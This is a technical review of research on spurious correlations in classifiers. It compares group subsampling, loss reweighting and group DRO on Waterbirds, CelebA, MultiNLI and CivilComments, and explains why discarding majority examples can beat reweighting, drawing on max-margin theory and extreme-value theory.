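Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) provide better evidence in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*. They measured how much of a dataset's difficulty comes from its spurious correlation. They trained one model with ERM and another with loss weights inversely proportional to group size, then compared the probabilities the two models assigned to the correct labels in the worst test group. The logarithm of the ratio, K, is positive if weighting helped. It was 1.00 on CivilComments and −0.15 on MultiNLI. K depends on the type of model, so these results, both from BERT, can't be compared with those on the image datasets. On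 this measure, MultiNLI is hard for reasons other than its spurious correlation, much as Idrissi and colleagues suspected.

Using K this way is somewhat circular. K is low where reweighting does not help, so it cannot independently explain why reweighting does not help. Bell and colleagues did get almost identical results when they replaced loss weighting with group DRO.

They conclude that MultiNLI is not a valid benchmark for methods against spurious correlations. But group DRO scored highest on it, at 75.6%, among the 22 methods they compared, so its advantage there is not just a result of one lab's tuning. When they dropped the benchmarks they judged invalid, the overall winner changed from group DRO to balanced sampling. Group DRO is still the better choice for someone who wants a good classifier on data like MultiNLI, whether or not the problem there counts as a spurious correlation.

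### Why did class subsampling do badly?

SUBY had the lowest average, 3.9 points below ERM. On CivilComments it scored 51.2%, 10 points below ERM and 16 below RWY. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that examples from the worst group may be so rare that SUBY selects none of them, and they advise against using it.

This cannot be right for these datasets, because SUBY keeps every example in the smallest class, and on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments the smallest group belongs to that class. All 56 waterbirds on land therefore stay in the training set, as do all 1,387 blond men. SUBY does shrink groups in the larger class, and on average it keeps about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. But on CivilComments, where SUBY did worst, no group falls below about 11,500 comments.

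Class balancing changes what an identity mention predicts. In the full CivilComments training set, 16.4% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, so a model using only the mention would still predict "not toxic". After SUBY the share is about 61%, against 40% for comments without an identity, which makes the mention a usable clue for toxicity. However, this cannot fully explain SUBY's result, because RWY produces the same percentages on average and scored 67.5%. The amount of data cannot fully explain it either, since SUBG keeps even fewer comments than SUBY and scored 71.8%. Perhaps the two problems are worse in combination, or perhaps the search found poor settings for SUBY, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. LaBonte and colleagues later found that the effect of class subsampling depends on how the groups are distributed within the classes.

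### What happened without validation group labels or strong regularization?

Idrissi and colleagues repeated the selection under two restrictions. In one, they chose models by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. In the other, they considered only runs with weak regularization, meaning the lowest weight decay and no early stopping. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets, with the loss in parentheses:

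| Method | Original selection | Selection by average accuracy | Weak regularization | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 (−15.6) | 64.1 (−9.4) | 39 |
| JTT | 74.1 | 54.4 (−19.7) | 64.2 (−9.9) | 74 |
| RWY | 76.2 | 63.1 (−13.1) | 69.7 (−6.5) | 39 |
| SUBY | 69.6 | 45.2 (−24.4) | 61.1 (−8.5) | 19 |
| RWG | 78.4 | 61.2 (−17.2) | 66.4 (−12.0) | 33 |
| SUBG | 78.8 | 68.4 (−10.4) | 77.3 (−1.5) | 5 |
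| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 (−14.9) | 70.2 (−10.3) | 39 |

SUBG lost the fewest points in both cases. It beat group DRO by 2.8 points with selection by average accuracy and by 7.1 with weak regularization. Its performance also changed little during long training, while RWY, RWG and group DRO peaked early and then declined. One reason is that discarding examples changes which points determine the decision boundary, whereas reweighting may not. But discarding examples is not enough by itself, since SUBY also does this and lost 8.5 points with weak regularization.

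An epoch of SUBG is nearly eight times as fast as one of group DRO, but it covers only a small part of the data, and the two methods can need very different numbers of epochs. On Waterbirds, the best SUBG runs needed about 175 epochs of 224 images, or 39,000 images in total. The best group DRO runs needed 6 epochs of 4,795 images, or 29,000, so SUBG did not reduce computation there. On CelebA, SUBG processed about 45,000 images and group DRO about 2.5 million. On the text datasets, SUBG reduced computation roughly 22-fold for MultiNLI and 7-fold for CivilComments.

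### Do group labels matter more for selection than for training?

Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most for model selection and less for training, but their results support this only in part. Balanced sampling gains 2.2 points on average from training group labels (RWG against RWY), and the best method that uses these labels is 4.3 points ahead of the best method that doesn't. Both gaps are far smaller than the 13 to 17 points that RWY and RWG lose without validation group labels. For subsampling, the two effects are about equal. SUBG is 9.2 points better than SUBY, and SUBG loses 10.4 points without validation group labels.

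The loss from selecting models without worst-group accuracy also depends on which criterion replaces it, and average accuracy is an especially poor choice. A model for CelebA can have a high average while it misses many of the blond people, who make up 15% of the training set. Worst-class accuracy, which needs only class labels, would reveal this. Yang and colleagues compared such criteria for deciding when to stop training. Across twelve datasets, worst-group accuracy was on average 2.4 points below the best achievable when they used worst-class accuracy, and 10.2 points below when they used overall accuracy. On CelebA the losses were 5.0 and 18.6 points. Idrissi and colleagues used different datasets and methods, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but much of the value they attributed to validation group labels seems to come from not using average accuracy.

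On Waterbirds the choice of criterion may matter less. A reweighting method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reached 90.9% with validation group labels and 89.3% without them, when it selected models by average validation accuracy. The paper attributes this to the similar distributions of the validation and test sets. Sagawa and colleagues had to control the background of every validation image to split the classes evenly between backgrounds, so a method that ignores the group labels still benefits from them.

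Training group labels can also add several points of worst-group accuracy. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, rebalanced the Waterbirds training set using examples whose predictions flipped when the input was slightly disturbed. This required no group labels at any stage and raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Rebalancing with the true group labels gave 85.8%.

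Labelling the validation set first makes practical sense because it is usually much smaller than the training set. CelebA has 19,867 validation images and 162,770 training images, so each validation label helps more. Researchers also still use group labels to select models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) picks the final model by worst-group accuracy for every method it compares, including those that train without group labels. Anyone who can run SUBG or group DRO already has group labels for the whole training set and could hold out some of it for validation. The situation in which SUBG loses 10.4 points should therefore seldom arise.

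### Should subsampling be tried first?

Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling before the other methods because it is fast, depends little on regularization and stays stable in long training. The recommendation fits SUBG but not SUBY, so it is useful only to people who have group labels for their training data. SUBG was also fairly easy to tune. Among its five best settings by validation accuracy, test worst-group accuracy varied by 0.4 to 2.7 points, depending on the dataset. The range was 15.7 points for RWY on CivilComments.

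On MultiNLI, a developer who tried only SUBG would have missed nine points of worst-group accuracy and could not have learned this from SUBG's results. SUBG is best seen as a low-compute reference point for more elaborate methods. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) still describes it and group-based loss weighting as strong baselines.

The paper also questions the advice to "just collect more data" when the goal is worst-group accuracy. Its results support this doubt for majority groups. On Waterbirds, RWG and group DRO trained on 3,442 more landbirds on land than SUBG did, but had no visible advantage over it. More examples from the smallest group would increase the amount of data SUBG can keep, and one more waterbird on land would let it keep four more images, one from each group.

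### Are the benchmarks too easy?

Because SUBG succeeds with so little data, Idrissi and colleagues suspect that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the remaining data. They do not settle which, and the answer probably differs between datasets.

Waterbirds does look easy in this sense. SUBG reached 89.1% with 224 images, though the network had already been trained on ImageNet and did not have to learn visual features from those images alone. All seven methods scored between 82.4% and 89.1%, which makes them hard to tell apart. MultiNLI does not fit this description. Group DRO scored 78.0% with all the data and SUBG scored 68.9% with a small part of it, so the discarded pairs held useful information. On CivilComments, the best method still misclassified 28% of the worst group.

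These benchmarks also make tuning easier. According to the notes to the *group DRO* code, the Waterbirds validation set is deliberately more balanced than the training set, to allow a stable comparison of ERM, reweighting and group DRO. Tuning on a skewed set would probably be noisier, the notes add. If the 1,199 validation images had the same proportions as the training set, only about 14 would be waterbirds on land, and a single image would change validation accuracy for that group by about 7 points. Delzer and Bender tested correction methods with little data and a validation set that also contained the spurious correlation. Model selection and hyperparameter tuning became unreliable because there were so few minority examples. All the scores in the main comparison by Idrissi and colleagues depend on model selection and tuning.

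## Why can discarding examples work when reweighting them does not?

Idrissi and colleagues found that group subsampling (SUBG) depended much less on regularization than group-balanced sampling (RWG), although both give every group equal weight in the training loss. Sagawa and colleagues had already proposed an explanation in 2020 for overparameterized models, which have enough capacity to fit every training example. Such a model can use the spurious feature to fit most of the data and memorize the few exceptions. Reweighting does not prevent this if training continues long enough, but removing majority examples can.

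### Larger models made more errors on the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues trained models of different sizes with loss weights inversely proportional to group size. For CelebA they used a ResNet-10, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and varied its width (which sets the number of units per layer) from 1 to 96. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. Wider networks fitted the training data perfectly, but their worst-group test error rose to more than 60% while their average test error fell.

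The Waterbirds models were logistic regressions on up to 10,000 random combinations of the features that a fixed, pretrained network extracted from each photograph. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with only 90 combinations. Models large enough to fit all the training data had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%, hardly better than the roughly 44% from ordinary training (ERM). Errors were highest in the smallest groups, waterbirds on land and, in CelebA, blond men, although the large models had classified every training example in those groups correctly.

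With subsampling, larger models did better. On CelebA, a large network trained on the 3.4% of the data that SUBG keeps had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best reweighted model, which was the narrowest, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. Longer training does not explain the difference. The subsampled networks trained for 500 epochs and the reweighted ones for 50, but the subsample is so small that the subsampled networks processed fewer images in total (2.8 million against 8.1 million).

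### The number of examples to memorize

A model that relies on the background in Waterbirds gets 240 of the 4,795 training images wrong, so it must memorize them to reach zero training error. If the best rule it can learn from the bird's shape were wrong for 10% of images (an invented figure), relying on shape would mean memorizing about 480. If training favours solutions that need less memorization, the model will therefore rely on the background. After SUBG, relying on the background would mean memorizing 112 of the 224 remaining images, compared with about 22 for shape.

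Sagawa and colleagues tested this idea on 3,000 artificial data points, with 90% in the majority groups and a core feature much noisier than the spurious one. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at about 55%. When they replaced the spurious signal with noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. Large models also beat all the small ones when the signal was kept but the majority and minority groups were made equal in size. Large models therefore did worse only when the data contained an informative spurious feature with few exceptions.

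### A linear model of memorization

To make the argument precise, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear classifier. The label y and the attribute a are each either 1 or −1. In the majority groups a = y, and in the minority groups a = −y. Each input has three parts:

- a core feature, equal to y plus random noise with variance $\sigma_{core}^2$
- a spurious feature, equal to a plus random noise with variance $\sigma_{spu}^2$
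- N noise features, which are unrelated to y and a, and whose squared length is about $\sigma_{noise}^2$ in total.

When N is much larger than the number of examples n, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. The classifier can therefore memorize a training example, which in this model means using that example's noise vector to change its score while leaving all other training scores almost unchanged.

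The classifier computes a score w·x from its weights w and predicts the sign. The maximum-margin classifier is the w with the smallest length ‖w‖ that satisfies y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example. It is the linear separator farthest from its nearest training points. Training ends up at this classifier, for reasons explained below, so whether it relies on the spurious or the core feature depends on which allows a shorter w.

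Memorizing makes w longer. To raise one example's score by c, the classifier must add c/$\sigma_{noise}^2$ times that example's noise vector to w, which adds c²/$\sigma_{noise}^2$ to ‖w‖². (This treats the noise vectors as exactly perpendicular.)

First consider a classifier that ignores the core feature, and suppose that the spurious feature has no noise. A weight of 1 on it gives every majority example a score of exactly 1 in the right direction. Minority examples get −1, so each needs an increase of 2:

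$$\|w\|^2 = 1+\frac{4\,n_{min}}{\sigma_{noise}^2}$$

Here n_min is the number of minority examples. Now consider a classifier that ignores the spurious feature. Noise gives the core feature the wrong sign in a fraction Φ(−1/σ_core) of all examples, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is 15.9% if σ_core = 1. A positive weight on the core feature leaves these examples with a negative score, so each needs an increase of more than 1, and a negative weight would be worse. Therefore, roughly,

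$$\|w\|^2 \ge \frac{\Phi(-1/\sigma_{core})\,n}{\sigma_{noise}^2}$$

The first expression grows with the number of minority examples and the second with the number of all examples. Sagawa and colleagues proved both kinds of bound without the simplifications. With 100 minority examples, 200,000 majority examples and the most noise their theorem allows, ‖w‖² is about 1,200 for the spurious classifier in their proof, and the simplified bound for any core classifier is about 57,000.

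Group balancing removes this advantage. Suppose half the examples are in minority groups and the spurious feature has a weight u between 0 and 1. Half of the examples then need an increase of 1 − u and the other half an increase of 1 + u, so the average squared increase is

$$\tfrac12(1-u)^2+\tfrac12(1+u)^2=1+u^2,$$

which is smallest at u = 0. Using the spurious feature only adds to the memorization.

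### What Theorem 1 states

The main theorem covers all linear classifiers, including those that mix the two features. It assumes that

- the majority groups contain at least 2,000 times as many examples as the minority groups
- there are at least 100 minority examples
- $\sigma_{core}^2 \ge 1$
- $\sigma_{spu}^2 \le 1/(16\ln(100\,n_{maj}))$, where n_maj is the number of majority examples
- $\sigma_{noise}^2 \le n_{maj}/600^2$.

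If N is large enough, the maximum-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability. The second half of the theorem covers a model without noise features, which cannot memorize. With a ratio of exactly 2,000, $\sigma_{core}^2=1$, $\sigma_{spu}^2=0$ and unlimited data, reweighted logistic regression has a worst-group error below 1/4.

These conditions are far more extreme than those in the benchmarks. The theorem requires 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, while Waterbirds has 19. The theorem proves that the mechanism can occur, but the evidence that it does occur on Waterbirds and CelebA comes from the experiments. The mechanism probably also occurs at lower ratios than the theorem requires. In the simplified calculation above, with σ_core = 1 and many minority examples, the spurious classifier has the smaller ‖w‖ whenever minority examples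 make up less than about 4% of the data.

Sagawa and colleagues also point out that a model may favor the spurious feature even when the core feature is accurate, if the core feature is more complex. In a related toy example by Idrissi and colleagues, the core feature has an error rate of only about 10⁻¹¹, but a linear model learns the spurious feature faster because its scale is four times as large. With 1,200 noise features available, ERM used the spurious feature and memorized the exceptions. SUBG produced a model based on the core feature. RWG did too, but only with careful early stopping.

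### Why do the weights stop mattering?

Suppose a linear model can separate the two classes perfectly. Write its parameters as w = Rv, where v has length 1 and gives the direction, and R is the length. Let $m_i = y_i(v\cdot x_i)$ be the margin of example i, that is, its distance from the decision boundary. For an example that the model classifies correctly with high confidence, the logistic loss is almost exactly $e^{-Rm_i}$. With a weight $q_i$ on each example, the total loss is therefore about

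$$\sum_i q_i\,e^{-Rm_i}=\sum_i e^{-R\left(m_i-\frac{\ln q_i}{R}\right)}$$

A weight of q thus has the same effect as reducing the example's margin by (ln q)/R. Once all examples are on the correct side, increasing R always lowers the loss, so R keeps growing during training and the effect of the weight shrinks. In Waterbirds, reweighting gives each waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of each landbird on land, and ln 62 is 4.1. This offsets a difference in margin of 0.41 when R = 10, but only 0.004 when R = 1,000. In the limit, only the smallest margin matters, and v approaches the maximum-margin classifier whatever the weights.

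Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal proof in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) gave a simpler argument for whole-number weights in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*. Giving an example a weight of 5 is the same as including it five times. The copies lie in the same place as the original, so the separator farthest from the nearest points does not move.

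Deleting training points can move the maximum-margin boundary. Suppose four landbirds lie at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and one waterbird lies at 6. The boundary is at 5, and it stays there even if the waterbird gets a hundred times the weight. If subsampling keeps only the landbird at 2, the boundary moves to 4, which leaves more room for waterbirds that were not in the training set. How far the boundary moves depends on which landbird remains, and one can analyze this with extreme-value theory.

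### How fast does the effect fade in neural networks?

The proof above concerns linear models and unlimited training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained a convolutional network to classify images as cats or dogs, using 5,000 training images of each and class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they no longer had a clear effect.

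The networks also made similar predictions for individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 models trained with different weightings agreed on the label of a test image. Among networks trained with the same weighting but different random starting points, 78% agreed. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the first uses a majority vote of nine networks for each weighting, which removes some random variation.

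When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training set, the network assigned more test images to the other class. Weighting the loss to compensate did not correct this. Both results match the theory. However, their data had no recorded spurious attribute, so the experiments do not measure worst-group accuracy.

The effect of the weights faded slowly. When BERT was trained to recognize paraphrases, its share of positive predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme weights. People usually train BERT for three or four epochs on such a task, and Idrissi and colleagues trained it for seven. We can therefore infer little from the limiting result about reweighting on MultiNLI and CivilComments when researchers train for the usual number of epochs.

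### Regularization and early stopping

If weights lose their effect because R grows, anything that keeps R small should preserve that effect. An ℓ2 penalty does this directly, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the effect of the weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training but does not penalize large parameters, did not restore it. They also found that the weights kept some effect in a residual network with batch normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside the network. The effect disappeared when they removed this step, and they could not fully explain why. Batch normalization is evidently not enough by itself, because the wide networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA also used it.

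Sagawa and colleagues also raised the penalty strength from 0.0001 or less to 0.1. Large reweighted models then had much lower worst-group error on CelebA, Waterbirds and the artificial data, but higher average error. Group DRO needs strong regularization for a similar reason. Subsampled models did well with both weak and strong penalties. Even with the strong penalty, a small reweighted model had lower worst-group error on CelebA than a large one, so the penalty did not fully solve the problem.

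Byrd and Lipton point out a practical drawback of this remedy. The strength of the penalty, which was meant for another purpose, now controls how much effect the weights have. The weights don't determine how strong the penalty should be, so developers have to tune it.

Early stopping ends training while R is still moderate, and it can work well. On CelebA, the best RWG model of Idrissi and colleagues had a worst-group error of 15.7%, close to the 15.1% that Sagawa and colleagues got from subsampling, although the networks and tuning differed. The RWG model was a ResNet-50, so reweighting can work with a large network if training stops early enough.

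*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studied how class weights affect this early phase. A small network was trained on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and separate common from rare digits by step 150, but it began to distinguish the two rare digits from each other only around step 183. With class weights, it made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70.

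Their mathematical model simplifies the network to two layers of parameters with a squared loss. Let each common class have r times as many examples as each rare one. Under the ordinary loss, the model takes √r times as long to learn the last distinction as the first, which is 3.2 times as long for r = 10. With weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size, the ratio is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{r+1}}{\sqrt{r}+1},$$

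or 1.13 for r = 10, and it never exceeds √2. The fitted model at the end is the same in both cases. The weights change the order in which the model learns, so they help only if training stops before the order ceases to matter. The analysis covers training data and imbalanced classes, and the step from rare classes to rare groups within a class is still an analogy.

### Is early-stopped balanced sampling a form of subsampling?

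Idrissi and colleagues suggest that early stopping also helps because the model has seen only some of the majority examples by then, which "amounts to subsampling the majority group". They put this share at 44% for CelebA after three epochs, but their own formula gives 44% after one epoch. After 6.2 epochs, the stopping point in their list of best settings, the model would have seen 97% of the majority examples, whereas SUBG keeps 2%.

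The other datasets show a similar gap. This table applies the same formula to the largest group in each dataset, using the stopping points in the paper's list:

| Dataset | Epochs of best RWG model | Share of largest group seen | Share kept by SUBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.0 | 64% | 1.6% |
| CelebA | 6.2 | 97% | 1.9% |
| MultiNLI | 2.0 | 64% | 2.3% |
| CivilComments | 3.0 | 74% | 8.6% |

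Stopping RWG even earlier would not reproduce SUBG. On CelebA, RWG takes about 0.16 epochs to sample 99% of the blond men, and by then it has also sampled about 8.5% of the non-blond women, more than four times the share that SUBG keeps.

The weaker claim that early-stopped RWG leaves out part of the majority data still holds on three of the four datasets. On CelebA it leaves out almost none, so leaving out data cannot be why early stopping works there. The growth of R is a better explanation, because it does not depend on how many different examples the model has seen.

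RWG also repeats minority examples very often, but repetition alone does not seem to be harmful. By 6.2 epochs on CelebA, each blond man has appeared about 180 times and each non-blond woman between three and four times. On Waterbirds, however, the best SUBG model saw each waterbird on land 175 times, once per epoch, while the best RWG model saw each about 64 times, and the SUBG model had slightly higher worst-group accuracy. This fits the memorization account, in which memorizing rare examples hurts only when a large majority makes the spurious feature useful.

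### Changing the loss so that weights keep their effect

Another reply is to keep all the data, train for as long as one likes, and change the loss function. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, proposed a loss with three adjustable numbers for each class or group:

$$\omega\,\ln\!\left(1+e^{\iota}\,e^{-\Delta\,y f(x)}\right)$$

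Here f(x) is the model's score, ω is an ordinary loss weight, ι is an additive term and Δ is a multiplier. For well-classified examples in a linear model, this is approximately $\omega e^{\iota}e^{-\Delta Rm}$. The product ωe^ι acts as a weight, so its effect fades as R grows, while Δ keeps its effect because it multiplies the margin. Kini and colleagues proved that, for separable classes, the result is a version of the maximum-margin classifier that puts the boundary farther from the class with the smaller Δ.

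On Waterbirds, they set Δ to (n_g/n_max)^0.3, where n_max is the size of the largest group. This gives 1 for landbirds on land and 0.29 for waterbirds on land. In a linear model, each waterbird on land would then need a score about 3.5 times as large as each landbird on land. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent after 300 epochs, averaged over ten runs:

| Loss | Alone | With group DRO |
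|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 68.1 ± 2.2 | 75.2 ± 2.1 |
| Additive terms only | 70.1 ± 2.6 | 74.3 ± 2.5 |
| Multipliers only | 75.4 ± 2.2 | 79.9 ± 1.5 |
| Both | 76.7 ± 2.3 | 78.9 ± 1.0 |

Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, equals the logistic loss when there are two classes. The multipliers brought most of the improvement, as the theory predicts for long training. Early in training, however, when all scores are near zero, a small Δ has the same effect as a small loss weight, so the rare group initially has less influence on the model. The additive terms can compensate for this and speed up training, but in the table their contribution is within the noise. Kini and colleagues did not compare their loss with SUBG on Waterbirds.

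Wang and colleagues changed the shape of the loss instead. Logistic loss falls exponentially as the score grows. They replaced this tail with one that falls like 1/z^α, where z is the score in the correct direction and α is a positive constant. For large R the weighted loss becomes

$$\sum_i \frac{q_i}{(Rm_i)^{\alpha}}=\frac{1}{R^{\alpha}}\sum_i\frac{q_i}{m_i^{\alpha}}$$

R is now a common factor and does not affect which direction v is best, so the weights still matter however long training lasts. Examples with larger weights end up with larger margins.

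They analysed a case with two classes, one τ times as large as the other in training but equally common in testing. With α = 1, the right weight for the small class was about τ³, so for an imbalance of 10 to 1 it would be about 1,000 instead of the usual 10. Under their assumptions, which include very high-dimensional data, the test error then tends to zero if the classes are far enough apart. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe enough.

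Wang and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 networks on 2% of CelebA, with groups of 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 images, until they fitted all the training data. Group weights made little difference with cross-entropy but improved test accuracy with the new loss, and squaring the weights improved it further. Early stopping helped both losses. They measured average accuracy on a test set with equal groups, which can hide poor accuracy on one group. They also describe cross-entropy with undersampling as a strong baseline, even though cutting each group to 33 images leaves only 132 here. Like discarding data, altering the loss can change what a large model finally learns, but it adds settings to tune that SUBG does not have.

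### When the model cannot fit every example

The argument against reweighting depends on the training data being separable. If the model has to make some errors, the weights determine which ones, however long it trains. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studied this case for the common technique of keeping a trained network's features fixed and refitting only its last layer on new data. The last layer has few parameters, so it often cannot separate the data.

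They considered two classes with normally distributed features and a squared loss. Let δ be the number of features divided by the number of examples, and let π be the share of the smaller class. The weight on that class that gives both classes the same error is

$$\rho=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes, and the second grows as data becomes scarce. For π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual weight is 4 and the formula gives 7. If each class mean lies two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, their equations give a worst-class error of 5.5% with a weight of 7, 9.1% with subsampling and 9.4% with no correction. Subsampling does poorly here because it leaves only 40% of the examples for the same number of features.

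The formula requires δ < 2π. When δ exceeds 2π, no finite weight makes the two errors equal. Subsampling keeps a share 2π of the data, so in that case the subsample would also contain fewer examples than features.

On CelebA, with straight hair as the label, Stromberg and colleagues found that smaller retraining sets needed heavier weights. With only 20 examples, their weight gave a much lower worst-class error than the usual ratio. Their formula did not predict the best weight exactly, and to apply it they had to count only the three directions that contained 99% of the variation in the features. Their theory covers balancing classes, not groups with a spurious attribute. Within those limits, a model that cannot memorize its training data does better with suitable weights on all the examples than with a balanced subset, which is the reverse of the ranking for overparameterized models.

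## Can discarding data be the best choice in theory?

In standard learning theory, more data is better. A typical guarantee covers every classifier in a finite family H that labels n independent training examples perfectly. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these classifiers have a test error of at most

$$\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Discarding examples lets more classifiers fit the remaining data, so the worst classifier that fits can only get worse, in both average and worst-group error. A bound on the error of every classifier that fits therefore cannot explain why subsampling helped on Waterbirds and CelebA. It does not rule out the gain either, because training produces one particular classifier, which need not be the worst.

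With long training on separable data, a linear model converges to the maximum-margin classifier. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022 preprint, published at ICML 2023) analyses how the position of this classifier depends on the amount of data.

### A larger sample reaches further into the tails

The simplest case has one feature and two classes. The feature has the same symmetric distribution in both classes, centred at −μ for the majority and at +μ for the minority. By symmetry, a boundary at 0 gives both classes the same error, and this is the lowest possible worst-class error.

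The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the rightmost majority example and the leftmost minority example, and no other example affects it. If the distribution has tails, a larger sample usually contains more extreme values, so the majority class extends further towards the minority class and shifts the boundary in that direction.

Extreme-value theory, the branch of probability that deals with maxima and minima, describes how far a sample reaches. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the deviations from the class centre. The tail function

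$$U(n)=F^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac1n\right)$$

is the value that one of n draws exceeds on average. With p majority and m minority examples, the two extremes lie near −μ + U(p) and μ − U(m), so the boundary is near

$$b=\frac{U(p)-U(m)}{2}.$$

Suppose both classes are Gaussian with variance 1. The majority class has 10,000 examples centred at −4, and the minority class has 100 centred at +4. Then U(10,000) = 3.72 and U(100) = 2.33. The rightmost majority example is near −0.28, the leftmost minority example is near 1.67, and the boundary is near 0.70. A minority example falls on the wrong side with probability Φ(−3.30), or about 0.05%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With the boundary at 0, the probability would be Φ(−4), or about 0.003%.

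Adding majority examples makes this worse. The table keeps the 100 minority examples and changes only the size of the majority class:

| Majority examples | U(p) | Boundary | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.33 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 0.38 | 0.015% |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.70 | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 4.26 | 0.97 | 0.12% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 1.21 | 0.27% |

Subsampling restores the setting in the first row, but loss weighting does not, because weights do not change the maximum-margin classifier. The extremes vary from sample to sample, so the boundary after subsampling has a standard deviation of about 0.3. When the boundary is 0.3 from zero, the worse-off class has an error of about 0.011%, still well below 0.05%.

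These are typical values, and the proven guarantees are much looser. For classes of 10,000 and 100 examples, the general theorem of Chaudhuri and colleagues would guarantee, with 80% probability, that the boundary from the full data is at 0.12 or more and the subsampled boundary is within 0.58 of zero. These ranges overlap, so the theorem does not show that subsampling is better at this size. In their theorem for Gaussians, the ratio between the two error bounds grows only with the twelfth root of the class ratio, so a hundredfold imbalance contributes a factor of about 1.5.

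### How much of the shift comes from the training objective?

Minority errors would rise in this example even if the learner knew both distributions exactly, as long as it minimized average error in the training proportions. Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, give the minority error of the best such classifier for two unit-variance Gaussians:

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{2}+\frac{\ln(\pi_0/\pi_1)}{\mu_1-\mu_0}\right)$$

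Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the class centres, and π₀ and π₁ are the shares of the majority and minority classes. With a class ratio of 100 to 1, the second term is 4.61/8 = 0.58, and the minority error is about 0.03%. If the classes are equally common, the second term is zero and the error is 0.003% again.

The average-error optimum (0.58) and the maximum-margin boundary (near 0.70) are shifted from 0 for different reasons. The optimum balances minority errors against majority errors, and loss weighting would move it to 0. The maximum-margin classifier has no training errors to balance, and its boundary moves only if the extreme examples change.

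### Distributions without tails

If a distribution has a finite upper limit, the largest value in even a modest sample is close to that limit, so a larger sample can raise it only slightly. Take two uniform distributions of width 1 that touch at 0. Measured from the class centres, U(10,000) = 0.4999 and U(100) = 0.49. The boundary for the full data is therefore near 0.005, which gives a minority error of about 0.5%.

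Subsampling removes this small bias but adds random variation of the same size, because the majority class now also has only 100 examples to determine where the boundary falls. The average worst-class error is again about 0.5%. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove a more limited result for uniform distributions, that ERM is at least as good as subsampling with probability at least about 1/16. This rules out a guarantee that subsampling beats ERM with high probability.

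Extreme-value theory classifies most common distributions into three types. Gaussian and exponential distributions are of the Gumbel type and have light tails, uniform distributions are of the Weibull type and have a finite maximum, and Pareto distributions are of the Fréchet type and have heavy tails. Chaudhuri and colleagues analysed only the Gumbel and Weibull types. Their abstract refers to "heavy tails", but their positive results concern distributions such as the Gaussian, whose tails are usually called light.

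### From classes to groups

With four groups and balanced classes, the boundary tilts instead of shifting. Let one feature be the core feature and the other the spurious feature. A group with label y and attribute a, each either 1 or −1, has its centre at

$$(y\,\|\mu\|,\ a\,\|\psi\|).$$

The two groups with a = y have p examples each, and the two with a = −y have m examples each. A boundary that uses only the core feature has the lowest worst-group error.

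Within each class, the centres of the majority and minority group are 2‖ψ‖ apart. Let r_p and r_m be the distances that samples of size p and m reach from their centres. If

$$r_p \ge r_m + 2\|\psi\|,$$

the minority group lies inside the cloud of majority examples. None of its examples can then touch the boundary, and the maximum-margin classifier is the same as if the minority groups did not exist. It separates the two majority groups, so its weights on the core and spurious feature have the ratio ‖μ‖ to ‖ψ‖. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove this for large samples, with a small allowance for random variation. Subsampling makes the clouds equally large, which restores the symmetry. For distributions without tails, r_p and r_m converge to the same value, and ERM finds the core-feature boundary without any help.

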